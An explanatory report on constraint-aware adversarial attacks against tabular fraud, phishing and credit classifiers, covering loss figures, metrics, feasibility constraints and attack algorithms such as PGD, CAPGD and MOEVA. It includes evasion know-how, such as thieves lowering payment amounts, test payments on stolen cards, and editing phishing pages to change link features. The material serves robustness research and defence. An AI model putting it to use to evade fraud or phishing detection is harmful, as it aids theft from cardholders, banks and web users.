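# Constraint-aware adversarial attacks on fraud, phishing and credit classifiers

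## How these classifiers work and what it means to evade one

Banks, web browsers and lenders use classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, to decide which payments, web pages and loan applications to trust. Companies train a classifier on past cases whose outcomes they know, then use it to score new ones. Some people would gain from a different score, such as a thief with a stolen card number, the operator of a fake login page, or an applicant whom a lender would refuse. An evasion attack changes an input given to a trained classifier so that the classifier gives the wrong answer, and the changed input is called an adversarial example.

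The best-known evasion attacks are on images, where changes too small for a person to notice can alter the classifier's answer. Fraud, phishing and credit classifiers mostly work on tabular data, which consists of records with named features of different kinds, such as an amount, a category or a count. An image is still valid with almost any value in a given pixel, but a loan record with an arbitrary number in one field may not describe a possible loan. An attack is constraint-aware if it changes only what the attacker controls and produces a record that could exist.

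### From a payment, a page or an application to a decision

When a customer pays by card on a shop's website, the shop sends the bank a request with the card number, the amount, the merchant, the time and perhaps some details of the device. The bank's software turns this request into a row of numbers. Some are copied from the request, such as the amount, and others summarise the card's history, such as the number of payments in the past day. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, note that banks usually run fraud detection on such aggregated features, because the same purchase may be ordinary for one customer and odd for another. The model converts the row into a score. If the score is above a threshold, the bank may decline the payment, ask for a one-time passcode or pass the case to an analyst.

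A phishing classifier takes in a web page's address, code and visible content. Typical features are the length of the address, the age of the domain, and whether a password form submits to another site. If the classifier's score crosses the threshold, the browser shows a warning before the page.

A loan application combines what the applicant states with what the lender looks up. In *FraudBench*, a benchmark of attacks on fraud and credit models, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) say that a borrower may influence the loan amount, income, purpose or term but cannot edit a credit bureau's records. A credit classifier's score estimates the risk of default, and the lender approves the application, refuses it or refers it to a person.

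The payment, the page and the application are real objects, which belong to the problem space. The rows of numbers that represent them belong to the feature space and are the model's only input. An attacker has to change the object, but most attack algorithms change the row.

### Who pays for the mistakes

A missed card fraud costs somebody the amount of the payment. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts losses on UK-issued cards at £594.9 million in 2025, across 3.78 million cases. Remote purchases, in which a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by mail order, made up £423.5 million of that, at an average of £132 a case. Banks refund almost all of these victims. The EBA (2025), the European Union's banking authority, and the European Central Bank put 2024 losses on cards issued in the European Economic Area at €1.329 billion, 29% more than a year earlier.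 Customers there are less protected than in the UK. According to PwC Legal's summary of the joint study, users bear 38% of card losses, ranging from 12% to over 87% between countries.

Worldwide card fraud losses fell 1.2% to $33.41 billion in 2024, the latest year with a total, according to Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). This equals 6.43 cents for every $100 spent. Card issuers, merchants and payment processors bear these losses.

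Phishing losses are harder to estimate. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 191,561 complaints from the public about phishing and spoofing in 2025, with $215.8 million in losses. Complaints have fallen from nearly 300,000 in 2023 (Strozniak, 2026, *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*). Yet the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that counts attacks whether or not anyone complained, observed 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, slightly more than the year before (APWG, 2026). The FBI's loss figure is almost certainly far too low. Its complaint data for 2025 include only $282.7 million of credit card and cheque fraud, while the United States' 41.87% share of the Nilson Report total works out at about $14 billion for 2024. Banks and merchants absorb most card fraud without filing a complaint, and money that a criminal takes with a phished password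 may well appear under another heading. The visitor or the visitor's bank bears the loss from a missed phishing page, while the browser maker loses nothing directly.

None of these totals includes false alarms. When a bank declines a genuine payment, the merchant may lose the sale and the customer may switch to another bank's card. Half of merchants report such false declines, according to figures from the payments company Adyen in American Banker's *Adyen says friendly fraud, AI pose threats*. When a browser wrongly blocks a page, a legitimate site loses visitors. When a lender wrongly refuses an applicant, the lender loses the interest and the applicant goes without the loan. If the lender instead approves someone who defaults, it loses whatever the borrower fails to repay.

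The threshold sets the balance between missed frauds and false alarms. Suppose a missed fraud costs M, a false alarm costs A, and the model estimates a probability p that a payment is fraudulent. Letting the payment through costs pM on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)A, so blocking is cheaper whenever p exceeds A / (A + M). If M is the British average of £132 and A is an invented £4, the bank should block any payment with more than about a 3% chance of fraud. Most of the payments it blocked near that threshold would be genuine, so a bank cannot answer evasion just by lowering the threshold until no fraud gets through.

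### Rare positives and misleading accuracy

Nearly everyone who pays by card is the cardholder, so fraud is rare. The public datasets that researchers use reflect this rarity to different degrees. In the table, which draws on Zeng and colleagues, a positive is a fraud or, in the loan data, a default.

| Dataset | Records | Positives | Accuracy if the model flags nothing | PR-AUC of a neural network before any attack |
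|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD (card payments) | 284,807 | 0.17% | 99.83% | 0.683 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.626 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 590,540 | 3.5% | 96.5% | 0.433 |
| LCLD (Lending Club loans) | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0.308 |

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly, is close to useless here. If 170 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that catches 136 of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine payments makes 998 false alarms and 34 misses, which gives it an accuracy of 98.97%. A model that flags nothing has a higher accuracy, 99.83%.

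Two other quantities describe the useful model better. Recall is the share of frauds it catches, here 80%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, here 136 out of 1,134, or 12%. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes this tradeoff across all thresholds as a number between 0 and 1. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores about the positive rate, so the same PR-AUC can be impressive on one dataset and poor on another. A random ranking would score about 0.20 on the loan data, so the model that scored 0.308 there was only modestly informative before any attack. On CCFD, a random ranking would score about 0.0017.

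The rarity of fraud also makes the measurements noisy. Zeng and colleagues use a tenth of each dataset and test on a fifth of that tenth. For CCFD, that leaves about 5,700 test payments, of which about ten are fraudulent. With so few frauds, the PR-AUC varied with a standard deviation of 0.189 over three repetitions, so small differences between models on that dataset should carry little weight.

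### Trees and neural networks

Much of the research on evasion concerns neural networks, but a bank may well use an ensemble of decision trees instead. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features (is the amount above $300? is the device new?) that ends in a number. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by those before it, and adds up their outputs. Zeng and colleagues describe these tree ensembles as a common production choice for fraud detection, and observe that neural networks for tabular data do not consistently beat them. One reason is that a tree can split on an amount, a count and a category without first putting them on a common scale, and it handles sharp cut-offs well.

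The type of model affects which attacks are practical. A neural network's output generally changes smoothly with its input, so an attacker can use the gradient, the list of slopes showing how fast the output changes with each feature, to calculate which small change would lower the score fastest. A tree ensemble's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the cut-offs. Its gradient is zero on the flat parts, so it does not show the attacker which way to change the input. This makes trees awkward targets for gradient-based attacks, but they are still vulnerable to attacks that try inputs and observe the outputs.

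### What evasion is, formally

Write x for the original row of features, y for its true class and f for the classifier. In the standard definition, which Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, trace to work on images, an adversarial example is a row x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The perturbation budget ε is the limit an evaluation sets on how far an attack may change a record. The subscript p specifies how the change is measured. With p = ∞, the measure is the largest change to any single feature. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the original and changed records, and with p = 0, it is the number of features that differ.

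An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged, while in a poisoning attack the attacker tampers with the data the model learns from. Lunghi and colleagues consider poisoning less of a danger for card fraud because outsiders generally cannot reach the training data and would struggle to inject enough transactions to shift a system that processes huge numbers of them every day.

Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they assume. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, including its parameters. A black-box attack uses only its outputs, which may be scores or just decisions. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters. An attacker without access can also train a substitute model, attack it with white-box methods, and hope that the result transfers to the target.

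White-box tests mostly show a worst case for defenders. Someone paying with a stolen card learns only whether the payment went through. Even this can be informative. Lunghi and colleagues describe a fraudster who compromises several cards and uses some of them for test payments to find out what the model classifies as genuine, accepting that the bank will block a few cards as a result.

### Projected gradient descent

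The basic white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the original row and repeats one update:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Proj_ε ( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y ) ) ).

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is given the true class y. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss would change with a small increase in each feature. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, up or down, so every feature with a non-zero slope moves by the same step α. If the step takes the row outside the budget, Proj_ε moves it back inside. In basic PGD, this projection only keeps the row close to the original and does not ensure that it is a valid record.

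This design is sensible for images because all pixels share one scale, typically 0 to 255, and a slightly different value is still a valid pixel. As Dyrmishi and colleagues explain, small changes in pixel intensity leave a picture looking much the same to a person, so the budget also ensures that the altered image still shows the same object. Tabular features have none of these properties, so two records with similar numbers may differ in meaning, and the altered record may be impossible.

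### A toy fraud score

An invented classifier with two features is enough to show the difficulty. Let

score = 0.004 × amount + 1 × new device − 2,

where the amount is in dollars and "new device" is 1 if the card has never paid from this device and 0 otherwise. The bank flags any payment that scores above zero. A thief tries to spend $400 from a new device. The score is 1.6 + 1 − 2 = 0.6, and the bank flags the payment. At $249 the score is 0.996 + 1 − 2 = −0.004, and the payment passes.

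An attacker could run PGD on the same payment. Researchers usually rescale numerical features first, so in this example one unit of the rescaled amount is $250, and the device feature is left as it is. Each unit of either feature then adds 1 to the score. For a fraudulent payment, the loss rises as the score falls, so PGD pushes both features down. With α = 0.1, each step takes $25 off the amount and 0.1 off the device feature. After three steps, the amount is $325, the device feature is 0.7 and the score is exactly zero, so the altered row passes.

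A device is either new (1) or not (0), so no real payment has a device value of 0.7. A thief who has only a new device must leave that feature at 1 and lower the amount by $150 to pass, which is 0.6 rescaled units, twice the change that PGD needed. An evaluation with a budget of 0.5 would therefore record a successful attack on this payment, even though the thief could not make any payment that passes within that budget. The same budget would also exclude a possible attack in which the thief gains the use of the victim's own device, because that moves the device feature from 1 to 0, a full unit.

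### From a changed row to a threat

A row that crosses the threshold shows something about how the model calculates scores, but it is a threat only if someone can produce that record and would want to. The thief can produce the $249 payment by choosing a cheaper item, but a credit applicant can't produce a row with a cleaner credit bureau history, however much it would lower the score.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether thieves make smaller payments to get past classifiers. The average loss per remote purchase fraud in Britain fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, and the consumer organisation Which? suggests that criminals may be choosing smaller transactions to avoid detection by banks. UK Finance attributes the fall to customer authentication and one-time passcodes. Both explanations could be true, and the average alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

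An attacker must also want to make the change that fools the model, since that change may remove the reason for the attack. An applicant who asks for a smaller loan may pass because the smaller loan really is safer, in which case the lender has made no mistake. The thief who drops from $400 to $249 gives up $151 of goods but still gets $249 worth. If the threshold were $5, the thief could still evade the classifier but would have little reason to bother.

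## What makes an altered record feasible

A borrower applies for $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, and an attack algorithm finds that the lender's model would approve the application if the amount were $9,000. Whether the borrower can use this finding depends on the rest of the altered row. An evasion is feasible only if the altered record satisfies the domain constraints, the rules that every genuine record obeys. The record must also differ from the original only in mutable features, those whose values the attacker can change. Finally, the attacker must be able to produce the real object behind the row and must gain more than the change costs. Studies tend to test only some of these conditions, and in many papers "feasible" means only that the altered row passed a list of rules.

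### Types, ranges and categories

The simplest constraints apply to one feature at a time. A count of late payments must be a whole number, and a loan amount must be positive. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) call these structure constraints in *CaFA*, a paper on an attack system of the same name. One of their examples is a phishing feature that records whether a page's code uses the mailto function, which opens an email. Like the new-device feature in the toy fraud score, it can only be 0 or 1, so a value of 0.5 breaks the constraint. Structure constraints are usually easy to obtain, because whoever built the features also chose their types.

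Ranges need more care because some follow from what a feature means, while others come only from the data. A share of links can't exceed 100% by definition. But if the largest loan in a training set is $40,000, a rule that caps the amount there will rule out a $45,000 application, even though one may be possible.

Categories cause a different problem. Neural networks take only numbers, so developers usually convert categories with one-hot encoding, which gives each possible value its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. If the columns stand for Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover, a Visa card is (1, 0, 0, 0). A gradient attack treats the columns as four separate numbers and may produce (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), which Zeng and colleagues describe as a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. No such card exists, but the row passes a range check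 because all four numbers lie between 0 and 1, and they even add up to 1. The row (1, 1, 0, 0) passes the stricter check that every entry is 0 or 1, but it is also impossible.

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) count a row as invalid if any one-hot block contains a value other than 0 or 1, more than one 1, or no 1s. The last test can wrongly reject a row, as they acknowledge, because a field missing from the input also leaves its block all zeros. Some developers also drop one column on purpose and use all zeros to represent the dropped category. The right rule therefore depends on how the model's developer prepared its inputs.

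### Relations between features

Other constraints tie several features together. When a borrower repays a loan in equal monthly instalments, the amortisation formula fixes their size:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1),

where r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. With r = 0.01 and t = 36, (1 + r)ᵗ is about 1.4308, and the instalment is 0.033214 times the amount. That gives $332.14 a month on $10,000 and $298.93 on $9,000. An altered row that lowers the amount to $9,000 but leaves the instalment at $332.14 describes an impossible loan. Each value in it is ordinary, so no check of one feature at a time will find anything wrong.

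There is more than one way to make the numbers agree again, and most of them break some other condition.

| Amount | Monthly rate | Term | Instalment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | 1% | 36 months | $332.14 | Breaks the formula |
| $9,000 | 1% | about 31.8 months | $332.14 | Satisfies the formula, but the term is not a whole number of months |
| $9,000 | about 1.62% | 36 months | $332.14 | A possible loan, but the lender sets the rate |
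| $9,000 | 1% | 36 months | $298.93 | A possible loan that the borrower can ask for |

A program that checks the formula must allow for rounding. The exact instalment on $10,000 is $332.1431, but lenders round to the cent, so a strict test of equality would reject genuine loans.

Phishing features have the same kind of relations. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe an altered row in which 100% of a page's links are empty (they lead nowhere) and 20% are external (they lead to another site). Each figure is possible alone, but they can't both be true, because a link that leads to another site isn't empty.

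Researchers write such rules in several notations. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) writes every constraint as g(x) ≤ b, where g is a function of the features and b is a fixed limit. A cap on the ratio of debt to income fits this form directly, and an equality such as the instalment formula becomes two inequalities, one in each direction. The attack follows the slope of g, so g must be differentiable, which suits sums and ratios better than a rule about whole numbers. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) instead defines a small grammar in which a rule compares arithmetic expressions built from features, constants and the values that features had before the attack. Including the old values allows rules about what an attacker can change. For example, a frozen feature must equal its old value,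 and a count that can only grow must be at least its old value.

### What the attacker controls

A record can satisfy every domain constraint and still be one the attacker can't produce. A borrower with missed payments, for example, can't produce a clean bureau history. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat a record's validity and the attacker's capability as separate questions, and in some of their tests they freeze the features the attacker can't change.

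Features are hard to sort into mutable and immutable. The lender calculates the instalment, so the borrower never enters it. An evaluation that froze the instalment for that reason, while letting the amount change, would produce the impossible loan with a $332.14 instalment. It has to recalculate the instalment whenever the amount changes. Some features are easy to change in only one direction. A thief can raise the number of payments on a card in the past day by making another payment, but can lower it only by waiting. Income is mutable if the lender takes the applicant's word for it, and much less so if the lender asks for payslips.

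The attacker may not know which features the model uses. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *TabularBench*, a benchmark of attacks on tabular neural networks, that credit models often include features that the lender computes internally and keeps secret. An applicant who changes one field on the form may therefore change several features without knowing it. In the system the paper sketches, a monitor checks the relations between features, quarantines any record that breaks one, and returns a rejection.

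A real applicant can't break the relations between the features that the lender derives and the inputs they are derived from. Whatever amount the applicant requests, the lender's software will compute a matching instalment. These relations are mainly a difficulty for researchers, who edit the row directly and have to restore by hand what the software would have kept consistent. The applicant's difficulty is predicting what values the derived features will take. However, a real applicant can enter contradictory values in the fields that applicants fill in, such as income and employment status, and a check for contradictions could catch this.

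### From a row back to a real object

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, formalized how altered rows relate to real objects. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) later published an extended journal version. An object z has the row x = φ(z), where φ is the procedure that extracts its features. For a phishing classifier, φ might count a page's links and measure its address. An attack on the row finds a change δ that makes the model misclassify x + δ. The attacker then needs a page z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ, but φ generally can't be run backwards, because many different pages share the same features and some rows correspond to no page. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

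They name four things that the designer of an attack on real objects should specify. The available transformations are the edits the attacker can make. The preserved semantics are what the object must still do afterwards, which for a phishing page means collecting passwords. Plausibility means that the object looks normal to a person inspecting it. Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives any automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code, before the object reaches the model. Lists of numerical rules miss most of this, so a row can pass every rule even though the page it describes has lost its login form.

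Edits to an object also tend to change features that the attacker didn't mean to change. Suppose a phishing page has ten links, of which eight are external and two are empty, and the model would pass the page if the share of external links fell to 40%. The attacker could add ten links to other parts of the same site, which makes 8 out of 20 links external. But this also doubles the number of links and lowers the share of empty ones from 20% to 10%. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the final row as x + δ + η, where η is the unplanned part of the change. η can raise or lower the model's score, and for complicated objects the attacker generally can't calculate it in advance.

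Two theorems in the paper connect rows with objects. Ω denotes the constraints on rows, and Γ denotes the constraints on objects, which include Ω and are usually stricter. The necessary condition for an attack on the object is that some change δ satisfies Ω and makes the model misclassify x + δ. The sufficient condition adds that for every δ that satisfies Ω, the attacker knows a sequence of edits that satisfies Γ and yields exactly x + δ. Images come close to meeting this added requirement, because an attacker can set each pixel independently, while web pages mostly fail to meet it. A loan application is a mixed case, since the applicant can enter almost any amount but can't enter a bureau score. A corollary covers such cases. If edits correspond exactly to some of the features, the attacker can confine the search to those features.

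The theorems also show that, in a test on rows, failing to find a successful change that satisfies Ω is evidence of safety only if the search was thorough and Ω allows every row that a real object could have. Finding such a change is evidence of a threat only to the extent that Ω excludes rows that no object has.

Pierazzi and colleagues also showed that attacks on real objects can be practical. They transplanted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, only ever adding code so that the malware kept working. The altered apps evaded a well-known malware detector and a hardened version of it, and each took a few minutes on average to produce. Unlike a malware author, who controls the whole app, a thief with a stolen card number controls rather little of the data a bank's model uses to assess a payment.

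### Where the rules come from

The most dependable source of constraints is the definition of the features. If one column is the length of a web address and another is the number of digits in it, the definitions alone establish that the second can't exceed the first. Simonetto and colleagues searched extensively for public datasets from real applications with clear feature definitions and relations that were either stated or could be inferred from those definitions, but found only five. Their credit data, from Lending Club, have 28 features and nine non-linear constraints, and their phishing data have 63 features and 14 linear constraints. A linear constraint only adds up features with fixed weights, as the rule about digits does, while the instalment formula is non-linear because it raises 1 + r to the power t.

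Feature definitions can't help determine feasibility when a dataset's publisher has hidden them. To protect customers' privacy, the publisher of CCFD, the card payment data with 0.17% fraud, used principal component analysis to replace most features with mixtures of the original fields. Zeng and colleagues note that no meaningful rules about amounts, merchants or times apply to these mixtures. Every altered row in CCFD therefore passes their feasibility check, because the check has no rules to apply.

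Experts can add rules that no definition contains, such as which combinations of job and income a lender would find absurd. This takes time and has to be repeated for every new dataset, but it is what researchers mostly do. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 19 studies that explicitly enforce relations between features, of which 14 used rules written by hand and five extracted them automatically.

Thirteen studies try to keep the relations intact without stating them, though some also enforce rules explicitly. Most often they use generative models, which learn from genuine records how features vary together and produce new records meant to look similar. This approach does not guarantee that any particular rule holds. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an experiment in which up to 99% of the generated records violated constraints.

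### Two ways to mine rules from data

Ben-Tov and colleagues mine denial constraints, which database researchers developed to find errors in records. A denial constraint lists comparisons between two records that must never all be true at once. For loans, one might be

not (rate = rate′ and term = term′ and amount < amount′ and instalment ≥ instalment′),

where the primes mark the second record. In words, if two loans have the same rate and term, the smaller one can't have an equal or larger instalment. To test an altered record, the program compares it with genuine records from the training data. The impossible loan of $9,000 at $332.14 fails as soon as the program compares it with the genuine loan of $10,000 at $332.14.

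Such rules can miss impossible records. In the same example, a loan of $9,000 with an instalment of $325 is just as impossible, but it passes the comparison with the $10,000 loan because both its amount and its instalment are lower. Comparing it with a genuine loan of $9,500 on the same terms, which has an instalment of $315.54, would reveal the error. The rule therefore limits the instalment to a range but doesn't give its exact value as the formula does, and how tight the range is depends on which genuine records the program uses for comparison. In their main setting, Ben-Tov and colleagues use one genuine record per constraint, because using the whole training set would be far too slow.

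Their constraints are soft, meaning a rule may remain even if up to 1% of the training data break it. Otherwise, a single malformed record could eliminate a useful rule.

They compare these rules with Valiant's constraints, which come from an algorithm that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984. The version they use first sorts the values of each continuous feature into a few bins, four in the case of the bank-marketing data. Each constraint then names one value for every feature and requires a record to match at least one of them:

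x₁ = s₁ or x₂ = s₂ or … or x_d = s_d.

The algorithm starts with all possible constraints of this form and deletes any that even one training record fails.

The remaining constraints hold for all the training data, but they are weak. For example, if a bank has never contacted a client before, the outcome of the previous campaign must be "unknown". Equivalently, either the number of earlier contacts is above zero or the outcome is unknown. "Above zero" can cover several bins, but a constraint can include only one of them, so it can't express this rule. Some versions of the algorithm allow several values per feature, but their running time grows exponentially, and Ben-Tov and colleagues consider them impractical. Bins also hide small changes. If $298.93 and $332.14 fall into the same bin, the constraints can't distinguish the possible loan from the impossible one.

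### How good the mined rules are

A set of rules is complete if every genuine record satisfies it, and sound if every record that satisfies it could be genuine. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because an empty set of rules is complete and a set that rejects every record is sound.

Ben-Tov and colleagues use data from a telemarketing task, in which the model predicts whether a client will buy a bank product. Nobody can list every possible client, so they estimate completeness and soundness on a sample of about 1,500 genuine records held out from the rule mining. Completeness is the share of these records that satisfy all the mined rules. To estimate soundness, they take a genuine record that satisfies the mined rules, change a value so that it breaks one of four hand-written "golden" rules, and check whether it now also breaks any of the mined rules.

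| Mined rules | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's constraints | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, very large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Valiant's constraints accept nearly all the genuine records, but also 92% of the deliberately broken ones. The 5,000 denial constraints catch three quarters of the broken records but reject 11.7% of the genuine ones, or about 175 out of 1,500. Each rule may only rarely reject a genuine record, but a record has to satisfy all 5,000, so the rejections add up. With 3.5 million rules, the constraints reject every broken record and nearly every genuine one.

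Denial constraints do better in the comparison mainly because their number can be adjusted. At the same completeness of 99.1%, the small set of denial constraints is slightly less sound than Valiant's constraints. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the set of 5,000 because it had the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of completeness and soundness), at 81.2%, compared with 14.7% for Valiant's constraints.

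The soundness figures also depend on the golden rules, and two of the four are doubtful. One requires every student to be single and no older than 35, but 0.2% of the records in the data break it. The other requires every administrator to have a secondary education. All the records comply, but a university graduate could also work as an administrator. When the test changes a young student's age to 50 and the mined rules reject the result, the test counts the rejection as correct, even though such a student could well exist. The 75.1% is therefore better read as agreement with four hand-written rules than as the share of impossible records that the mined rules would catch.

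The choice of rules strongly affects how vulnerable a model appears. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran their attack on the bank data with different sets of denial constraints. The attack found a rule-abiding evasion for about 78% of records with a set whose F1 score was 13%, but for only about 30% with a set that scored 80%. The drop is partly a correction, since better rules exclude more impossible records, but it may also be partly an artefact, because the stricter set rejects more genuine records too.

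On phishing data the chosen rules were more complete, at 95.4%, but a trial on real pages exposed gaps. The mined rules included the fact that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but they missed subtler dependencies between the shares of different kinds of links. One reason may be that, to save time, Ben-Tov and colleagues only let a rule compare a feature with the same feature in another record. Such a rule can exclude 100% empty links alongside 20% external ones, but it can't add the two shares together, so it would take many separate rules to exclude every pair that exceeds 100%. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the general rule by hand in one line. Even that rule fails for 0.1% of the records in the dataset, which suggests that the published features contain a few errors.

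### How many published attacks check

All 53 studies in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues measure how often their attacks succeed. Forty-four also consider feasibility in the attack or its evaluation, eight ignore it, and one leaves it to future work. Thirty-eight studies account for types, ranges or encodings, 33 for mutability, and 28 for relations between features. Only 13 account for all three, so about three quarters of the published attacks could produce a record that breaks a basic condition undetected.

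A study may count as handling relations between features even if it handles only simple ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a gradient attack that yields realistic records only where no relation involves more than two features, which rules out data governed by the instalment formula, because that formula involves four.

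Conditions that are hard to write as rules get even less attention. Eleven of the 53 studies consider whether an altered record would look plausible to a person, and six consider whether its true class stays the same. Some researchers reject the requirement that the true class stay the same for tabular data, arguing that an attacker who gets what they want from a feasible record is a threat even if its true class has changed. The review excluded attacks that change the object before feature extraction, such as the Android attack, so its counts cover only research on altered rows.

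## How attack algorithms keep within the constraints

Plain PGD ignores domain constraints and almost never produces a record that could exist. When Ben-Tov and colleagues ran it against neural networks trained on phishing, bank-marketing and income data, it fooled the networks every time, but at most 4.9% of the altered records on any dataset also satisfied the mined rules. Attack designers have tried four main remedies: penalising broken rules, repairing the record after each step, evolving candidates by trial and error, and passing the altered record to a constraint solver.

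### Penalties for broken rules

Constrained projected gradient descent (C-PGD) comes from the 2021 *Unified Framework* paper that defined a grammar for writing rules. It keeps PGD's loop of small steps but climbs a different function:

L′(x) = L(f(x), y) − Σᵢ penalty(x, ωᵢ).

L is the usual loss, and each ωᵢ is a rule. The penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) gives a penalty for each kind of rule.

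| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | a − b if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
| a equals b | the difference between a and b, ignoring its sign |
| a is one of several listed values | the distance from a to the nearest listed value |
| two rules must both hold | the sum of their penalties |
| at least one of two rules must hold | the smaller of their penalties |

One of their credit rules is that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. A record with 12 open accounts and 10 in total would have a penalty of 2. The impossible loan of $9,000 at $332.14 a month would have a penalty of 33.21, the difference between its instalment and the correct one. Reducing that penalty by gradient descent lowers the instalment but also raises the loan amount back up, because both changes narrow the gap. If the lower amount fooled the model, raising it partly undoes the attack.

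C-PGD adds up two unlike quantities, so it can produce a record that scores well on one and badly on the other. When Ben-Tov and colleagues gave it a very loose budget and a small penalty weight, it fooled the networks more than 99% of the time, but only 3.7% of its phishing records, 10.9% of its bank records and 25.5% of its income records met the constraints. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, gave it a tight budget and found the opposite failure: on credit data, it did not lower the accuracy of any of the five models they tested.

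The step size probably explains part of that second failure. C-PGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule,

ηₖ = ε × 10^−(1 + ⌊k / ⌊K/7⌋⌋),

where k is the current iteration, K is the number of iterations and the brackets mean rounding down. Simonetto and colleagues ran it for ten iterations. With K = 10, ⌊K/7⌋ is 1, so the step shrinks tenfold every time: 0.1ε, 0.01ε, 0.001ε and so on. These add up to about ε/9. If each step is as long as its step size, the attack can't use more than a ninth of its budget, and a longer run or a gentler schedule might have done much better.

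Rules that require whole numbers cause a separate difficulty. If a yes-or-no feature starts at 1 and the attack moves it to 0.9, the nearest permitted value is still 1, so the penalty pushes the feature back to where it started. The penalty pushes it toward 0 only once it falls below 0.5.

### Repair after each step

Simonetto and colleagues built a stronger version, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), which keeps the penalty and adds a repair. Each iteration has two lines:

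z = P( xₖ + η ∇L′(xₖ) )

xₖ₊₁ = R( P( xₖ + 0.75 (z − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ) ).

P moves the record back inside the budget. The first line is an ordinary gradient step. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path when the gradient keeps changing direction. R repairs the record by finding rules that set one feature equal to an expression in the others and recalculating that feature. If the gradient step lowers the loan amount to $9,000, R sets the instalment to $298.93, as the lender's software would.

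CAPGD also adapts its step size, which starts at 2ε. At a few checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased L′, or if the best value so far has stopped improving. CAPGD runs from two starting points, the original record and a random one within the budget. Ordinary PGD often uses a random start as well, which helps it escape local optima, according to *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025). With constraints, a random start also helps because the area around the original record may contain only invalid records.

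With these changes, CAPGD found valid evasions for 6,597 records on which two older gradient attacks, C-PGD and LowProFool, had both failed. The tests covered four datasets and five types of neural network. C-PGD succeeded on 132 records, and LowProFool, which tries not to alter the features most correlated with the outcome, succeeded on three. CAPGD also succeeded on all of those records.

Simonetto and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Without the repair, CAPGD became weaker only on credit data, where the robust accuracy of one network, TabNet, rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. The phishing rules are inequalities and if-then conditions, so the repair has nothing to recalculate there. Removing the adaptive step weakened the attack more widely. For example, the robust accuracy of TabTransformer, a phishing model, rose from 10.9% to 34.6%.

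Repair can fail in several ways. The recalculated instalment is also an input to the model, so restoring it may raise the score again. Because R acts after P, it may move the record outside the budget, and the final check then rejects it. Many rules don't define any one feature, so R can't repair them. On data about botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which came with 360 rules, CAPGD fooled none of the five models.

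### Evolution instead of slopes

The *Unified Framework* paper also introduced MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that needs no gradient. It starts with a population of altered copies of one record and scores each copy on three objectives: how strongly the model still favours the correct class, how far the copy is from the original, and how much it violates the constraints. It then makes new copies by combining and randomly changing old ones, keeps the best, and repeats.

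MOEVA compares copies on each of the three scores separately, whereas C-PGD adds the scores together. One copy beats another outright only if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. The population can therefore hold both a valid record that does not yet fool the model and an invalid one that does, and mixing them may produce a valid record that fools the model. MOEVA handles whole-number, category and if-then constraints without special difficulty because it only has to check whether a copy breaks them.

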